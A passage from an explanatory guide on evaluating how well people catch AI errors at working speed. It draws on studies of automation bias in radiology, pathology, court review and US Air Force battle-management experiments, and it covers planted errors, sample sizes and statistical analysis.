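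The results varied so much that the average can't predict how a particular system will perform. They may also have changed over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

Because the 2024 analysis ends in June 2023, it covers few experiments with modern language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results from the same team's newer system, in which AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the results. In October 2026 the system covered 420 papers on generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced that shortfall to 0.20. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes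 came from experiments that tested the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether people improved on the AI. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, but their earlier analysis found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies.

### A case where people kept up with a better AI

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, July 2026), a study of court work, had a more encouraging result. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can rule for the creditor by default, after checking that the claim meets the legal requirements. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive up to 30,000 requests for default judgments a year, and the staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each. The study sampled 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and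 found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment.

Researchers built a tool that suggests whether each legal requirement is met and quotes the passages in the case file that support its suggestion. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review 12 real cases each, with or without the tool. Averaged over seven requirements, the students were right about 88% of the time without the tool and 94% with it, while the tool alone was right 93% of the time. Students with the tool also spent 26% less time per requirement on average. On the five requirements where the reduction was statistically significant, it ranged from 24% to 34%.

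The study meets the second standard, but it is unclear whether it meets the first, because students using the tool beat the tool alone by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. Still, the students did not worsen the results of an AI that was better than they were, as people did in most of the earlier experiments. One likely reason is that they could check a quoted passage much faster than they could find it in a file of about 55 pages.

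Students had up to ten minutes per case, so the test did not reproduce the court's pace. Worledge and colleagues expect that with less time, unaided reviewers might miss more defects, which would make the tool more useful. But the tool might also save less time, and it would save none if both groups used all the time they had. The software also marked as satisfied every requirement that a student had not finished reviewing, and this rule would matter much more under a four-minute limit.

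The gain in accuracy also doesn't mean that students caught more defects. On the requirement about the debtor's address, accuracy rose from 85% to 92%. The published rates imply that wrong rejections fell from about 25 to 9, while missed defects rose from six to seven out of 19. Two other requirements had no defects in the sample. A test that uses only naturally occurring cases will often have too few defects, and the usual solution is to add errors.

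### Planted errors

A planted error is a wrong AI output that the evaluator deliberately puts among the test cases. The best source of planted errors is the AI's own mistakes, which the evaluator can find by running the AI on a large set of stored cases with known answers.

Inventing errors is quicker but can make the test unrealistic. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* describes a test of how well AI models and people find mistakes in radiology reports. The researchers inserted 127 errors modelled on common patterns, but acknowledge that these can't capture the variety of real mistakes. When they examined 800 consecutive real reports, they found 117 errors, and omissions were the most common type. Someone who invents errors by changing the text of a report can easily forget to leave things out as well.

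Missing information can do as much damage as false information. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, they found a median of 71% when working alone but only 39% when using the AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, apparently reporting on the same experiment, says the test included 14 AI misses and 14 false alarms. Including both types of error let the researchers see what happened when the AI raised a false alarm and when it missed a cancer.

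The AI's real failures may also be concentrated in a few unusual cases. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, eight pathologists each reviewed 115 cases with an AI's help. They missed a carcinoma in 35 reviews. The AI was also wrong in 19 of those reviews, which involved only six cases. Some of the six had image artifacts, and in others the cancer lay beneath a normal-looking surface. In four of the six, pathologists made the correct diagnosis when they worked without the AI. A small random sample of cases might have included none of the six.

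Before the test, two experts should grade each planted error by the harm it would do if reviewers missed it, because some errors are more dangerous than others. In the pathology study, for example, one pathologist accepted the AI's diagnosis of high-grade dysplasia (a serious precancerous change) when the patient had cancer. Missing the lesion or calling it low-grade would have been more dangerous. Grading the errors in advance also prevents anyone from deciding afterwards that the ones reviewers missed were unimportant.

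The experts should also grade how conspicuous each error is, according to what a reviewer has to do to notice it:

1. Read the output, as with a misspelt medicine.
2. Compare the output with information on the same screen.
3. Open another document.
4. Know something that the record doesn't contain, such as new vaccination guidance.

The comparison of Models A and B showed that haste matters most for errors that are hard to spot. A test that contains only obvious errors will produce too high a catch rate and will probably underestimate the effect of haste.

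The evaluator can plant different kinds of error in the same proportions as the AI makes them, or plant extra serious errors and then weight the results to match the AI's real mix. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of minor errors and 30% of serious ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 50%. If four fifths of the AI's real errors are minor, the catch rate for the real mix is 62%. The evaluator should also report the 30%, because it matters most for safety.

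### What a high share of errors reveals

A much-cited mammography experiment shows the benefits and limits of planting many errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating, with group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

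| Experience | Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Because so many of the suggestions were wrong, Dratsch and colleagues could measure how each group responded to wrong advice. If only 5% of them had been wrong, each radiologist would have had to read 240 mammograms to see 12 errors. Their results are strong evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, including some with many years of experience.

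The study doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The radiologists never rated the images without suggestions, so the gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from correct ones. Sánchez also notes that the AI was simulated and that the ratings had no consequences for patients.

The error rate may also have changed how the radiologists behaved. People who see the AI fail in three cases out of ten may become suspicious and check more carefully than they would in practice, but the ten correct suggestions at the start may have made them more trusting. The experiment can't separate these effects. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on another test with a 30% error rate, which the researchers say shows the direction of the bias rather than its frequency in screening.

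AI misses are very rare in real screening. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of studies on screening mammograms, puts them at 0.02% to 0.12%, depending on how readily the AI raises an alarm. Even at the higher rate, a radiologist would encounter only about 12 misses in 10,000 mammograms. False alarms are far more common, at 11% or more in the same review. An evaluator therefore has to set the shares of misses and false alarms separately, because one overall error rate would hide this difference.

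### Why people miss rare errors

People tend to miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2005, and *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites their later work, which found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one. Both habits save time and avoid false alarms, but they also cause people to miss more targets.

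*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the same pattern among people who label data. As targets became more common, labelers missed fewer and raised more false alarms. In one of its studies, people missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the cases contained one. For someone who reviews AI outputs, the target is an AI error, and a better AI makes errors rarer. Most research on the effect concerns visual search, so it is uncertain how large the effect is when people read drafts or check prescriptions.

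Evaluators often try to correct for a high share of planted errors by reweighting the results. They combine the catch rate and false override rate from the test with the AI's real error rate to calculate the joint error rate. This corrects the mix of cases, but it assumes that people would behave the same way if errors were rare.

Suppose a quarter of the AI outputs in a test are wrong, and people catch 70% of the errors and overturn 4% of the correct outputs. Reweighting these results to a real error rate of 5% predicts a joint error rate of 5.3%, of which missed AI errors make up 1.5 percentage points. In real use, people who expect few errors might catch only 50% of them and overturn 1% of the correct outputs. The joint error rate would then be only 3.45%, but missed AI errors would make up 2.5 percentage points of it. If missed AI errors are the dangerous ones, the test has made the service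 look safer than it is.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) shows how large such changes can be. The study used 758 mammograms that radiologists had originally read in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Half came from women who had cancer or developed it within two years. Three other radiologists then read this set without AI, and again with AI at least six weeks later.

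| | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | 61% | 2% |
| Test without AI | 81% | 33% |
| Test with AI | 75% | 14% |

Reweighting the results of the test without AI to match the real cancer rate would still lead us to expect radiologists to recall a third of healthy women. The original radiologists had recalled 2% of them.

The test may even give the wrong direction for the AI's effect on cancer detection. The AI seemed to make the radiologists find fewer cancers, but this was because they were unusually alert during the test and the AI drew them towards its own setting, which suited ordinary screening. In ordinary screening, the AI might have helped radiologists find more cancers, since it flagged 69% of them on its own, while the original radiologists had flagged 64% before they discussed the cases.

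The high share of cancers probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If the test radiologists had only been more willing to recall women, their ability to tell cancers from other cases (d′) would have stayed about the same, but it fell from about 2.4 to 1.3. They had no earlier images, biopsy histories or reports of symptoms, which may have made the task harder. Test cases should include everything that reviewers can look up in actual use.

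The most direct way to check for a prevalence effect is to run part of the test at a realistic error rate. For example, one group might see wrong outputs in 5% of cases and another in 20%. If the two groups' catch rates are similar, reweighting is reasonably safe. If they differ, the 5% group gives the better estimate, although a less precise one. Starting each session with a long run of ordinary cases also helps bring people's expectations closer to those they have at work.

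### How a long series affects the result

Testing a rare error takes many cases, and a long series may change how people check. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues had 47 people identify the occupations described in 50 short biographies, with predictions from an AI. Each block of five biographies contained one wrong prediction. Among those who did all 50 in one session, the share accepting the wrong prediction rose from a little under half to about 60%, according to the fitted trend. The time they spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10.

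Shorter sessions did not clearly reduce overreliance, as they should have if the long session was the cause. Other participants did five biographies at a time, with at least an hour between sessions. But some of them found the many sessions annoying, so the breaks may not have kept them fresh. They may also have come to trust the AI with experience, which would happen in real use too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cause remains unclear.

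A test should present about as many cases in a row as people face at work. A doctor who checks three drafts between patients may rely on the AI less than a test with 50 drafts in a row suggests. For a screener who checks hundreds of images in a shift, a test with 20 images may underestimate overreliance. Spreading the planted errors evenly over the session lets the evaluator compare the share people catch at the beginning with the share they catch at the end.

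### How many errors the test needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the catch rate falls from 60% with ample time to 40% at working tempo. A common aim is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of errors needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 × √(2q(1 − q)) + 0.84 × √(d1(1 − d1) + d2(1 − d2)))² / (d1 − d2)²

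Here d1 and d2 are the two catch rates and q is their average. For catch rates of 60% and 40%, n is about 97 errors per condition. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the evaluator needs about 1,940 cases per condition to get 97 errors. Planting errors so that 10% of the outputs are wrong reduces this to 970 cases, and raising the share to 25% reduces it to 388. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 60% versus 50%, takes far more errors, about 388 per condition, or 7,760 cases at the natural error rate of 5%.

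A high share of errors leaves fewer correct outputs for measuring false overrides. Detecting a rise in the false override rate from 1% to 3% requires about 770 correct outputs per condition. A test of 970 cases with 10% errors has 873 correct outputs, but a test of 388 cases with 25% errors has only 291. In this example, 10% is a good compromise and closer to the real rate. At 26 seconds each, 970 checks take about seven hours, which a team can share.

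These numbers assume that every decision is independent, which is wrong when the same person makes many of them. A careless reviewer will miss many errors and a careful one few, so ten decisions by one person provide less information than ten by different people. If different people work in the two conditions, the evaluator multiplies the number of errors by

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of errors each person sees and r is the correlation between decisions by the same person. With five errors per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, and the test needs about 136 errors per condition. That means 28 reviewers who each check 50 outputs, five of them wrong. Five reviewers could never be enough at this correlation, because even an unlimited number of errors would give no more information than 50 independent decisions. If the same people work in both conditions, the stable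 differences between them cancel out, and the test can be smaller.

The number of different errors matters as well. Showing one error to 100 people reveals a lot about that error but little about others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports 360 readings, all from nine readers and 20 scans. Inexperienced readers rated scans with a false AI finding as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions. The difference between the groups is large, but it depends on a few people in each group and a small set of scans.

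Testing the joint error rate directly takes many more cases. Suppose the error rate is 5% with and without the AI. Showing that the AI doesn't raise it by more than one percentage point takes about 5,900 cases in each arm, with a one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power. Planting errors greatly reduces the number of cases needed to estimate this rate, but the estimate then depends on how people respond to the higher share of errors.

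### Who should take part

The participants should be people who will use the system, because users differ in how they respond to it. In the 2026 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people recruited from online work platforms gained less from AI than other participants. In the mammography and aneurysm experiments, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced readers the most. A test with only senior specialists could make a system look safer than it will be when junior doctors use it at night. Volunteers may also be unusually keen on AI, so participants should be drawn at random from the rota, including night staff and temporary workers.

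Test participants should also have practised with the tool. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. With feedback, people using AI tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (g = −0.17). The difference is uncertain, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, but it suggests that results from first-time users may not predict well how experienced users would perform.

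Practice should resemble real use, since it also teaches people how far to trust the AI. A few weeks of ordinary use before the test is best. If that is impossible, the evaluator can run practice sessions in which the AI makes errors as often as it does in real use, until the time participants take to check its output levels off. Participants should get feedback only if users will get it in real use.

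A general course on AI can't replace this practice. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Those who received advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received advice without them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

Experience with the work can matter as much as experience with the tool. The law students in the default-judgment study were new to these cases and quite willing to reject them. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests that Worledge and colleagues examined, although six had serious defects. Staff who have approved hundreds of similar requests might respond to the tool's warnings very differently from the students. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court.

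## How to run the test at working speed and analyse the results

After choosing the people, cases and speeds, the evaluator has to get the people to work at those speeds. The method matters because each way of hurrying people puts pressure on a different part of the decision.

### Four ways to impose speed

The evaluator can take the evidence away after a fixed time, as Hua and colleagues did with faces. This controls how long people look at the evidence but not how long they think afterwards, and it makes them answer from memory. A doctor checking a draft reply can go back to the patient's record until she sends the reply, so taking the material away would test her memory as much as her checking.

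A countdown for each case, which Rosbach and colleagues used with pathologists, limits the combined time for looking and thinking. It is easy to assign at random, but people can't save time on an easy case and use it on a hard one. The evaluator also has to decide what happens when the time runs out. If the software accepts the AI's output, every unfinished check of a wrong output counts as a missed error. If it drops the case, the hardest cases disappear from the results. The test should use the same rule as the service. If the service has no cut-off, the clock should only warn people and leave the case open.

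With a quota, reviewers get a batch of cases and one deadline, such as 75 cases in an hour, and can divide the time as they see fit. But they know from the start how much work there is, and no urgent case arrives halfway through. They may also rush the last cases, so each reviewer should get the cases in a different order. Otherwise the cases at the end of the batch will look harder than they are.

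In a live queue, cases arrive while the reviewer is working, the screen shows how many are waiting, and phone calls or urgent messages interrupt her. The evaluator can copy the arrival times and interruptions from the service's logs. In the invented service with four reviewers, each reviewer handles 75 cases an hour on an ordinary day, at 48 seconds per case, and about 112 an hour on the busiest days, at 32 seconds per case.

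A queue is closest to most jobs because people usually decide how closely to check each case as work piles up. A doctor reviewing drafts, for example, has no fixed limit of 26 seconds for each one. But with a queue, the evaluator can't control the checking time. A slow reviewer builds up a longer backlog than a fast one and so works under more pressure, even if both get the same cases at the same moments. A simulated queue also leaves out the chance to ask colleagues and the risk of harming patients.

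Some problems appear only in real workplaces. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review written for the US Air Force, describes an AI for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand.

An evaluator who can run two methods should use a countdown to measure the effect of time and a queue to estimate the error rate the service will have. If the catch rate in the queue is much lower than the countdown results predict for the same checking times, interruptions or the sight of the backlog are probably lowering it further.

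### Setting up the session

A one-hour test gives little evidence of how well reviewers will perform in the fifth hour of a shift. If a longer test is impractical, some reviewers can take the one-hour test at the end of a normal working day.

Pay can distort the result. People who get a fixed fee per case earn more by hurrying, whatever speed the evaluator wanted. A bonus for accuracy can reward people who check nothing, because someone who accepts every output scores 90% if 90% of the outputs are correct. A bonus should therefore count missed errors and false overrides separately, weighted by the harm each does. Employees can take the test during paid working time instead. Their managers shouldn't see individual results, because people who fear for their jobs may check more carefully than they normally would.

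In a simulated queue, some of the errors that a reviewer misses can come back an hour later as complaints that she has to deal with while new cases are arriving. This consequence is milder than knowing that a patient may die, which no simulation can reproduce.

Reviewers also need to practise at the test speeds, because someone who has only used the tool without a time limit will spend part of a 14-second check finding the right button.

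The test software should log the same events that are logged in live service, plus the number of cases waiting and how long the reviewer had each document open. This lets the evaluator distinguish a reviewer who never opened the medication list from one who read it and still missed the error. More time might help the first reviewer, while the second may need training.

Confidence ratings show whether people know which of their decisions are doubtful. But a rating that takes three seconds uses up a fifth of a 14-second check, so the clock should stop while people give it, or they should rate only one case in ten. The National Academies also list workload, trust and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on) as useful measures for teams of people and AI. These can help explain a low catch rate but can't replace the catch rate as a measure. For example, most of the doctors who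 missed the errors in Biro and colleagues' drafts called the drafts trustworthy.

### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

Since April 2025, the US Air Force has tried out AI decision support on professional crews deliberately put under stress, in a series of events called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). At each two-week event in Las Vegas, programmers from several companies and the Air Force build tools for battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during combat. Military crews then use the tools in simulated battles.

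In DASH 1, the tools suggested which actions were possible and permissible against a target. US and Canadian crews first worked through a scenario without the tools and then through a similar one with them. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the crews' average decision time fell to a seventh. The software itself generated three times as many valid solutions, with an error rate similar to people's. Because the unaided run came first, practice may explain some of the gain in speed. If half the crews had started with the tools, the Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the tools.

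DASH 2, in July 2025, dealt with choosing the best weapon for a target. Companies tried out their tools with the crews in 45-minute simulations, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Major General Robert Claude, who helps lead the programme, said people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the AI was 400 times as fast, since it took 1/120 of the time and produced more than three times as many plans. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. The two officers were presumably measuring different things.

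Neither number measures the speed of a final decision. If a crew needed five minutes to check the AI's plans and choose one, the whole decision would take a little over five minutes instead of 16, which is only about three times as fast.

The volume of output also limits what a crew can check. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A crew that spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours. In practice, the crew has to rely on the tool's ranking and look at only the first few, so errors near the top of the list matter most.

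Some of the plans would not have worked. Claude's example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. The headline calls such errors hallucinations, but in this example the AI failed to account for the weather rather than inventing something. Omissions like this are hard to catch because the plan looks complete. Having ten plans to choose from may not help, since a tool that ignores the weather can make the same mistake in all ten. The official account says the software was about as accurate as people, and that one tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time. A single correction to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

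In DASH 3, held in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had an hour to solve problems that involved several branches of the armed forces. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* reports that junior and senior operators took turns. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and 48% of the plans were valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations.

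The AI's lead is impressive, but the comparison favoured it in several ways. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund explains that the organisers deliberately put the crews under stress and outside their normal training. Everyone got about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents, which people often forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company with the best tool had cleaned all the data beforehand. The comparison also sets the best of several tools (97%) against people in general (48%). The simulation couldn't fully include the weather, so the organisers announced its effects manually. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the tools had overcome the weakness Claude described.

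In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in an experiment called MASH. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a captain as saying that their crew had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* adds that developers sat behind the crews and kept changing the tools, and that the crews submitted more and better plans in the second week. That is a good way to develop software, but the gain combines the effects of better tools and more practice. In a test, the software has to stay the same and the developers have to stay out of the room. Linking tools also lets errors build up. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in only 73% of cases.

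| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, speed | Baseline | Not given | Seven times as fast |
| DASH 2, speed | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in 8 seconds | Not given |
| DASH 2, valid plans | Not given | 70% for one tool | Not given |
| DASH 3, speed | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | Not given |
| DASH 3, valid plans | 48% | 97% for the best tool | Not given |
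| MASH, speed | 1 task in 50–60 minutes | Not given | 5 or 6 tasks in that time |

The published accounts give no error rate for crews working with the AI. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some of the AI's plans as "80% solutions" that gave her crew something to build on, so people did change the plans. The most important missing figures are how many of the AI's wrong recommendations the crews caught and how many of its good ones they spoiled.

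The separate results can't fill this gap. If a tool is right 97% of the time, review by crews reduces errors only if they are more than 32 times as likely to change a wrong plan as a correct one. The fact that people produce valid plans only 48% of the time doesn't show whether they can do this, because checking a plan is a different task from making one. A battle manager who would never have thought of a plan may still see at once that it fails in cloud.

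The Air Force may have more data than it has published. Its researchers recorded workload and teamwork in DASH 2. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software used at a later event in 2026 that measured each run, with and without the tools, in real time, but it gives no error rates. Introducing a survey experiment on automation bias in the military, Resnick Samotin (2026) also says there is limited evidence on how armed forces actually interact with AI.

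Adding the catch rate would take little work, since the Air Force already grades plans for validity. The graders would have to judge both the tool's recommendation and the crew's final plan for the same problem, without knowing which was which. The evaluator could plant a few errors, such as the infrared weapon under cloud, to make sure there were enough to count. Grading will get harder if, as Ohlund expects, future experiments use problems with no perfect answer. Several experts would then have to grade each plan, and the evaluator would have to report how often they disagreed.

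### Why the evaluator must assign the time at random

An organisation with good logs may be tempted to skip the experiment and compare the quick checks in its logs with the slow ones. The result can be badly wrong, because people spend more time on hard cases. In this invented log, reviewers caught more errors of each kind when they took longer:

| | Obvious errors caught | Subtle errors caught | All errors caught |
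|---|---|---|---|
| Quick checks | 85% of 90 | 30% of 10 | 80% of 100 |
| Slow checks | 95% of 20 | 50% of 80 | 59% of 100 |

Slow checking looks much worse than quick checking overall because most of the slow checks were of subtle errors. A manager who saw only the last column might tell reviewers to speed up. If errors had been randomly assigned to quick or slow checks, each row would have had about the same mix. With equal numbers of both kinds of error, quick checks would have caught 57.5% of the errors and slow checks 72.5%.

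Statisticians can adjust for difficulty if somebody has graded it, but the grades never include everything that makes a reviewer pause. Random assignment also balances, on average, the differences that nobody recorded.

In the simplest design, every reviewer works at every speed, in a random order and on different days, so that the habit of hurrying doesn't carry over. Each case should appear at every speed, but with different reviewers, because someone who has seen an error once will recognise it. In a live queue, the evaluator can't assign the time for each case but can decide at random which sessions are busy and which are quiet.

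The analysis then has to compare results by the speed people were assigned and ignore how long they actually took. A reviewer in the 26-second condition may spend 15 seconds on one case and 40 on another, and sorting those cases by time taken would bring back the problem with the logs.

### From single decisions to error rates

The next step is to find out why the rates changed. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well reviewers tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Their decision threshold, written c, measures how much evidence they need before they change an output. Both use the catch rate d and the false override rate f:

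c = −½ × (z(d) + z(f))

When the threshold c is zero, a reviewer is as likely to overturn a correct output as to let a wrong one through. A higher c means she is more reluctant to change anything. If haste raises c but doesn't change d′, reviewers can still tell wrong outputs from correct ones as well as before, but they intervene less. If d′ falls, they have become worse at telling them apart. If a reviewer catches all five of the wrong outputs she is shown, the z of the proportion caught is infinite. Adding a half to the number caught and one to the total avoids this, and turns five out of five into 92%.

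Groups can be equally accurate but use different thresholds, as Benk and Miller (2026) found in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, a study of 290 people in Britain. Participants judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. One group worked without AI, and another saw a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A third could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation. The last two groups got a recommendation, one with an explanation and the other with tools for exploring alternatives.

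People who saw only the recommendation took 28.9 seconds on average, and those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But all three groups that saw recommendations had a lower threshold than people without AI, meaning they needed less evidence to say a theme was present. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as people without AI.

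If the question were whether a suspect matches the evidence, a lower threshold would mean more false accusations and fewer missed culprits. An evaluator who compared only accuracy would have called the designs equal and bought the faster one. That may well be the right choice, but the buyer should know which errors come with it. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling the answers apart, yet their thresholds were no different. (Nobody in the experiment was a professional, so this is weak evidence about experts.)

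The experiment has limits as a guide to a test at working speed. Benk and Miller's threshold is for saying that a theme is present, so it doesn't show how readily people overruled the AI. Each person judged only ten cases after training, so it could have missed small differences in accuracy. People also chose their own pace, so the two times resulted from the designs. The experiment doesn't show how the slower group would have done with 29 seconds, which a service with half a minute per case would need to know.

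Simple counts also ignore the fact that some reviewers are better than others and some errors are easier to spot. A mixed-effects logistic model estimates the effect of speed while allowing for both:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b·h + u + v

P is the chance that a particular reviewer catches a particular error, and P/(1 − P) is the odds. The variable h is 1 when the reviewer is hurried and 0 when she has ample time, so b is the effect of haste. Each reviewer has a u, which is positive if she catches more errors than the average reviewer. Each case has a v, which is positive if its error is easier to catch than average. The model treats the reviewers and errors in the test as samples from larger populations. Without u and v, it would treat every decision as independent, and its intervals would be too narrow. Testing a third speed requires another term like b·h.

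If b is −0.85, haste multiplies the odds of catching an error by 0.43. A reviewer's chance of catching an error would then fall from 74% to 55%, or from 95% to 89% for an error that is easier to catch. Because the loss depends on the starting point, the evaluator should convert the result back into percentages and average them over the people and cases. Fitting the same model to the correct outputs, with P as the chance of overturning one, gives the effect of haste on false overrides.

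With plenty of data, b can also vary from case to case, which shows which kinds of error have the largest drop in catch rate when reviewers hurry. A small test doesn't provide enough data to estimate so many terms, and the calculation may fail to converge. In that case the evaluator can compare each reviewer's own catch rates at the different speeds.

The last step is to calculate the joint error rate and its 95% interval. The calculation has to use the AI's real error rate, p, because the test contains extra planted errors. The bootstrap gives the interval without difficult formulas. A computer draws a new group of reviewers from the real ones, so that some appear twice and others not at all. It does the same with the cases, recalculates the joint error rate and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If p comes from a limited test, the computer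 should redraw that too, because 50 errors in 1,000 stored cases, for example, are compatible with a true error rate from about 3.8% to 6.5%.

### A sample results table

All the numbers in this table are invented. Thirty reviewers each checked 50 AI outputs at each of three speeds, and five of every 50 outputs were wrong. In real use the AI is wrong in 5% of cases.

| Invented results | Ample time | 26 seconds | 14 seconds |
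|---|---|---|---|
| Median checking time | 58 s | 25 s | 14 s |
| Wrong outputs caught | 129 of 150 (86%) | 108 of 150 (72%) | 75 of 150 (50%) |
| Serious errors caught | 27 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Missed errors where the reviewer never opened the record | 4 of 21 | 19 of 42 | 57 of 75 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 27 of 1,350 (2.0%) | 30 of 1,350 (2.2%) | 41 of 1,350 (3.0%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 3.1 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
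| Threshold, c | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Joint error rate | 2.6% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| 95% interval | 1.6–3.6% | 2.4–4.6% | 4.1–6.7% |
| Error rate of people alone | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Error rate of the AI alone | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The median checking times come first because they show whether people worked at the intended speed. If people in the 14-second condition had actually taken 25 seconds, the other figures in that column would be for the wrong speed.

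People with the AI do much better than people alone at every speed, so the service should keep the software. Whether it should keep the review is less clear. At 26 seconds, the whole interval lies below the AI's own error rate of 5%, so review reduces errors. At 14 seconds, the interval includes 5%, and the test can't show whether review helps or harms. (These intervals allow for differences between reviewers but treat the AI's error rate as exact. A bootstrap that also redrew the cases would make them wider.)

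The error rate was 1.9 percentage points higher at 14 seconds than at 26, with an interval from about 0.2 to 3.6, so the extra haste probably does raise the error rate. The difference needs its own interval because the separate intervals for the two speeds can overlap a little, as they do here, even when the difference is unlikely to be chance. Since the same reviewers worked at both speeds, comparing each reviewer with herself would usually make the interval for the difference narrower.

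When reviewers have 14 seconds instead of ample time, the joint error rate roughly doubles, but the AI errors they miss rise from 0.7% to 2.5% of all decisions. The share of serious errors they catch falls from 90% to 40%. With only 30 serious errors, the true catch rate at 14 seconds could be about 25% to 58%, and even 58% may be too low for emergencies.

Sensitivity falls and the threshold rises, so hurried reviewers are worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones and more reluctant to step in. If they became even more reluctant, the joint error rate at 14 seconds could drop to about 4.3%, because they would overturn far fewer correct outputs. But they would then catch only about a quarter of the AI's errors, which would be a bad trade-off if those errors are the dangerous ones. The row on unopened records suggests that it would be better to start by getting reviewers to open the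 record. At 14 seconds, reviewers missed 57 of the 75 errors without opening it, whereas with ample time they had usually opened it even when they missed the error.

If a tenth of the cases come on the busiest days and the rest resemble the 26-second condition, the service's overall joint error rate will be about 3.7%. The evaluator should also report the 5.4%, because that is the rate for patients who write on those days.

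## How to confirm the result in live service, and what clinical trials have shown

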